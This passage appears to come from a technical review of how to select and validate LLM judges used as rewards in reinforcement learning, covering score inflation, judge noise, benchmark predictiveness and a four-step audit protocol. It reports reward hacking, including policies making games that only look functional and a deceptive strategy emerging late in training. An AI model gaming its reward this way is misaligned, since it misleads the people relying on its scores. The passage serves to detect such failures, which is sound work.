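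Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation trained the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the 3B judge. This conflicts with Wahi's result, where asking for reasons first seemed to help. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then stick to it in its verdict. If so, a result from a much larger model is a poor guide, and a team should test both orders with its own judge.

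### Lowering an inflated scale

The judge in *CogEvol* was a vision-language model that scored screenshots of web pages from 0 to 5 on six qualities. Its scores were far too high at first. Of 500 pages that a 27-billion-parameter model produced before reinforcement learning, 91% got the maximum score for scientific correctness. After the team rewrote the judge's prompt to describe what a page at each level looks like, that share fell to 3%. The table shows the share of these pages that scored 4 or 5.

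| Quality | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 59% | 29% |
| Readability | 84% | 41% |
| Aesthetics | 92% | 47% |
| Following the instructions | 94% | 52% |
| Teaching value | 89% | 59% |
| Scientific correctness | 97% | 65% |

Subtracting a point from every score would also empty the top of the scale, which would make the judge stricter but no better. The team therefore compared the scores with human ratings of 128 other pages. The rank correlation rose from 0.672 with the old prompt to 0.741 with the new one. Subtracting a constant can't change a rank correlation, so the new prompt must have changed the order of the pages or separated some that had tied.

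The evidence for better ranking within a group is weaker. The 128 pages came from eight prompts, with eight pages per prompt from a small model and eight from a large one, and the correlation was calculated over all of them together. A judge can achieve a high correlation by telling the two models' pages apart. The team could have calculated the correlation separately for each group of eight, since GRPO compares pages within a group. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate judge prompts, and if it used the same 128 pages to choose the prompt and to measure the gain, the reported gain is somewhat too large.

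The finished reward also included a program that operated each page's controls and gave a score of zero if nothing worked. This raised the rank correlation slightly, to 0.749, but lowered the ordinary correlation from 0.715 to 0.675, because people had given some credit to 13 of the 18 pages that the program failed. Those pages looked complete. The check still made the reward better for training. The team had earlier trained two policies from the same checkpoint on the same data, one with the check and one without. The score for educational games rose by 5.8 points with the check and fell by 12.1 points without it, as the unchecked policy learned to make games that looked good in a screenshot but didn't work.

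### Separating signal from the judge's noise

If a judge gives the same answer a 7 on one call and a 9 on the next, some of the spread within a group is only noise. The *Thomson* team, which trains models for legal and tax work, measures how much. It takes a fixed sample of prompts with several answers each, has the judge score every answer several times under the same settings, and computes two variances:

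- noise variance: how much repeated scores for one answer vary, averaged over all answers
- group variance: how much the scores vary among answers to the same prompt when each answer gets only one score, as in training

The second contains both real differences and noise, so the ratio of signal to noise is

signal-to-noise ratio = √(group variance / noise variance − 1)

If the group variance is 1.5 and the noise variance is 0.5, the ratio is √2, or about 1.41, and two-thirds of the variance among rewards is signal. At a ratio of 1, half is signal. If a judge's scores don't depend on the answers, the two variances are equal on average and the ratio is 0.

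The team uses the test to reject bad combinations of judge model, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. The test needs no human labels, so a team can repeat it after every change to the judge. According to the report, the ratio is an imperfect measure, but it did predict whether a reward would rise during training. However, a reward can rise without the answers improving, and a judge that consistently prefers long answers would get an excellent ratio, so the test doesn't replace the team's comparison with expert assessments.

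The test can also miss saturation. A probe like those of Xie and colleagues does the same calculation every time, so its repeated scores hardly differ. With so little noise, the saturated 8B probe would have a very high ratio even with a spread of 0.0005. Checking the spread as well as the ratio would catch this.

Averaging several calls to the judge reduces the noise in its scores. If noise makes up half the variance of a single score, it makes up only a sixth of the variance when five independent calls are averaged. In the BlueLM-GUI project, task success rose from 72.52% to 77.42% with a stricter judging procedure that included five repeats. That is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the repeats from that of the stricter procedure.

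Lowering the judge's sampling temperature also makes its scores more repeatable. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used a temperature of 0.1 for this reason. But a repeatable verdict can still be uncertain. If a judge that chooses between two one-word verdicts passes an answer 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, it passes that answer 88% of the time at 0.1. Most of the measured noise disappears, but the judge has no better basis for its verdict. Averaging calls at a temperature of 1 would give the answer a score of about 0.55, which preserves the uncertainty.

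### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks for reward models can help shortlist judges using little compute, and two studies have compared benchmark scores with training results. Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024) trained a policy with each of nine reward models and had members of the public compare the policies' answers. A reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the outcome fairly well. Its results in its weakest subjects were a better predictor than its average, presumably because a policy can exploit a weakness in any subject.

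RewardBench 2 (2025) found that benchmark scores were closely related to the results of best-of-n sampling, but less closely to those of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, reward models with low scores trained poor policies, but a high score didn't guarantee a good policy. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy could do much worse than expected from their scores. Both studies tested conventional reward models, so their findings may not fully apply to an LLM judge with a rubric. The findings support using a benchmark to rule out weak candidates, but not to choose among strong ones.

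### A protocol

These results suggest four tests, each more expensive and more conclusive than the last. A team with many candidate judges can run the second test first, because it needs no human labels.

1. **Check the ranking of strong answers.** Physicians grade four strong answers to each of 50 questions, mostly from the policy itself, with a few near misses among them. At ten minutes per answer, this takes 33 hours and gives 300 pairs of answers to the same question. The team measures how often each judge ranks a pair as the physicians do, counts a tie as half, and reports the share of ties separately. The advantage correlation summarises the same data in the form GRPO uses, and the probabilities need their own check on the policy's current answers.

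2. **Measure spread and noise within groups.** The policy writes eight answers to each of 100 training prompts, and each judge scores every answer five times, which takes 4,000 calls. The team calculates the tie rate, the uniformity rate, the typical spread and the signal-to-noise ratio. It then repeats the test on stronger answers, such as best-of-n winners chosen by another judge, because a judge that separates today's answers may be saturated by next week's. None of these studies establishes a cut-off, so the test is best for rejecting extreme cases, such as a judge that gives most groups a single score.

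3. **Train briefly, with a random reward for comparison.** Each remaining judge trains the same starting policy on the same prompts, at least twice. In a further run, the team shuffles the judge's scores among the answers to each prompt. This keeps the spread and the ties exactly as they were but removes any connection with quality. If the policy improves as much with shuffled scores, the judge can't take credit for the improvement.

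4. **Have people audit late answers blind.** Physicians compare answers from the last checkpoint with answers from earlier ones, without knowing which is which or how the judge scored them.

The random-reward control matters because some gains may not require a good judge. In Xie and colleagues' study, training with each of the five judges raised the policy's score from 0.232 to at least 0.506, even with the judge that ended up giving everything full marks. The starting policy was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and one of its answers just repeated definitions. Some of the gain may have come from correcting simple faults like this, but the study had no random-reward run to show how much.

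A different judge should score the short runs. *Rubric-Grounded RL* reports that the reward rose on held-out prompts as well as on training prompts, but the same judge scored both, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge would show the same pattern. The paper acknowledges not measuring the judge's agreement with people or other judges. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of language agents that operate in continuous time, an apparent quality advantage became a disadvantage for all seven models when a judge from another model family scored the same transcripts. The two judges' rankings of the models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. When the first judge could no longer see the agents' private reasoning, most of the advantage disappeared for six of the seven models.

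The team should also report results by type of prompt, because a large drop on one type can produce only a modest drop in the overall score. In *CogEvol*, the 27-billion-parameter policy trained without the check for working controls scored 59.6 over all web pages, compared with 63.7 for the released model. On games, it scored 18.8, compared with 57.6 for the released model.

A short training run can be enough to rule out a judge, but a judge that does well in one may still fail in a full run. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies' deceptive strategy seems to have emerged late, so the audit has to use answers from the end of the full run. It should include a random sample and a separate sample of the answers the judge scored highest.

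It also matters which policies are compared. In a blind audit of 100 pairs, members of Xie and colleagues' team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 and the untrained policy in six, with 13 ties and nine undecided. This is good evidence that training helped, but it couldn't have revealed over-optimisation, because a policy can get worse after its peak and still be far better than when it started. The medical team should therefore also compare the last checkpoint with one from the middle of the run. If physicians prefer the later answers 60% of the time, the 194 pairs calculated earlier give an 80% chance of detecting this, and judging them takes about 32 hours at ten minutes per pair. If physicians prefer the earlier answers even though the judge's score has kept rising, the team should go back to the earlier checkpoint and add the later answers to the calibration set.
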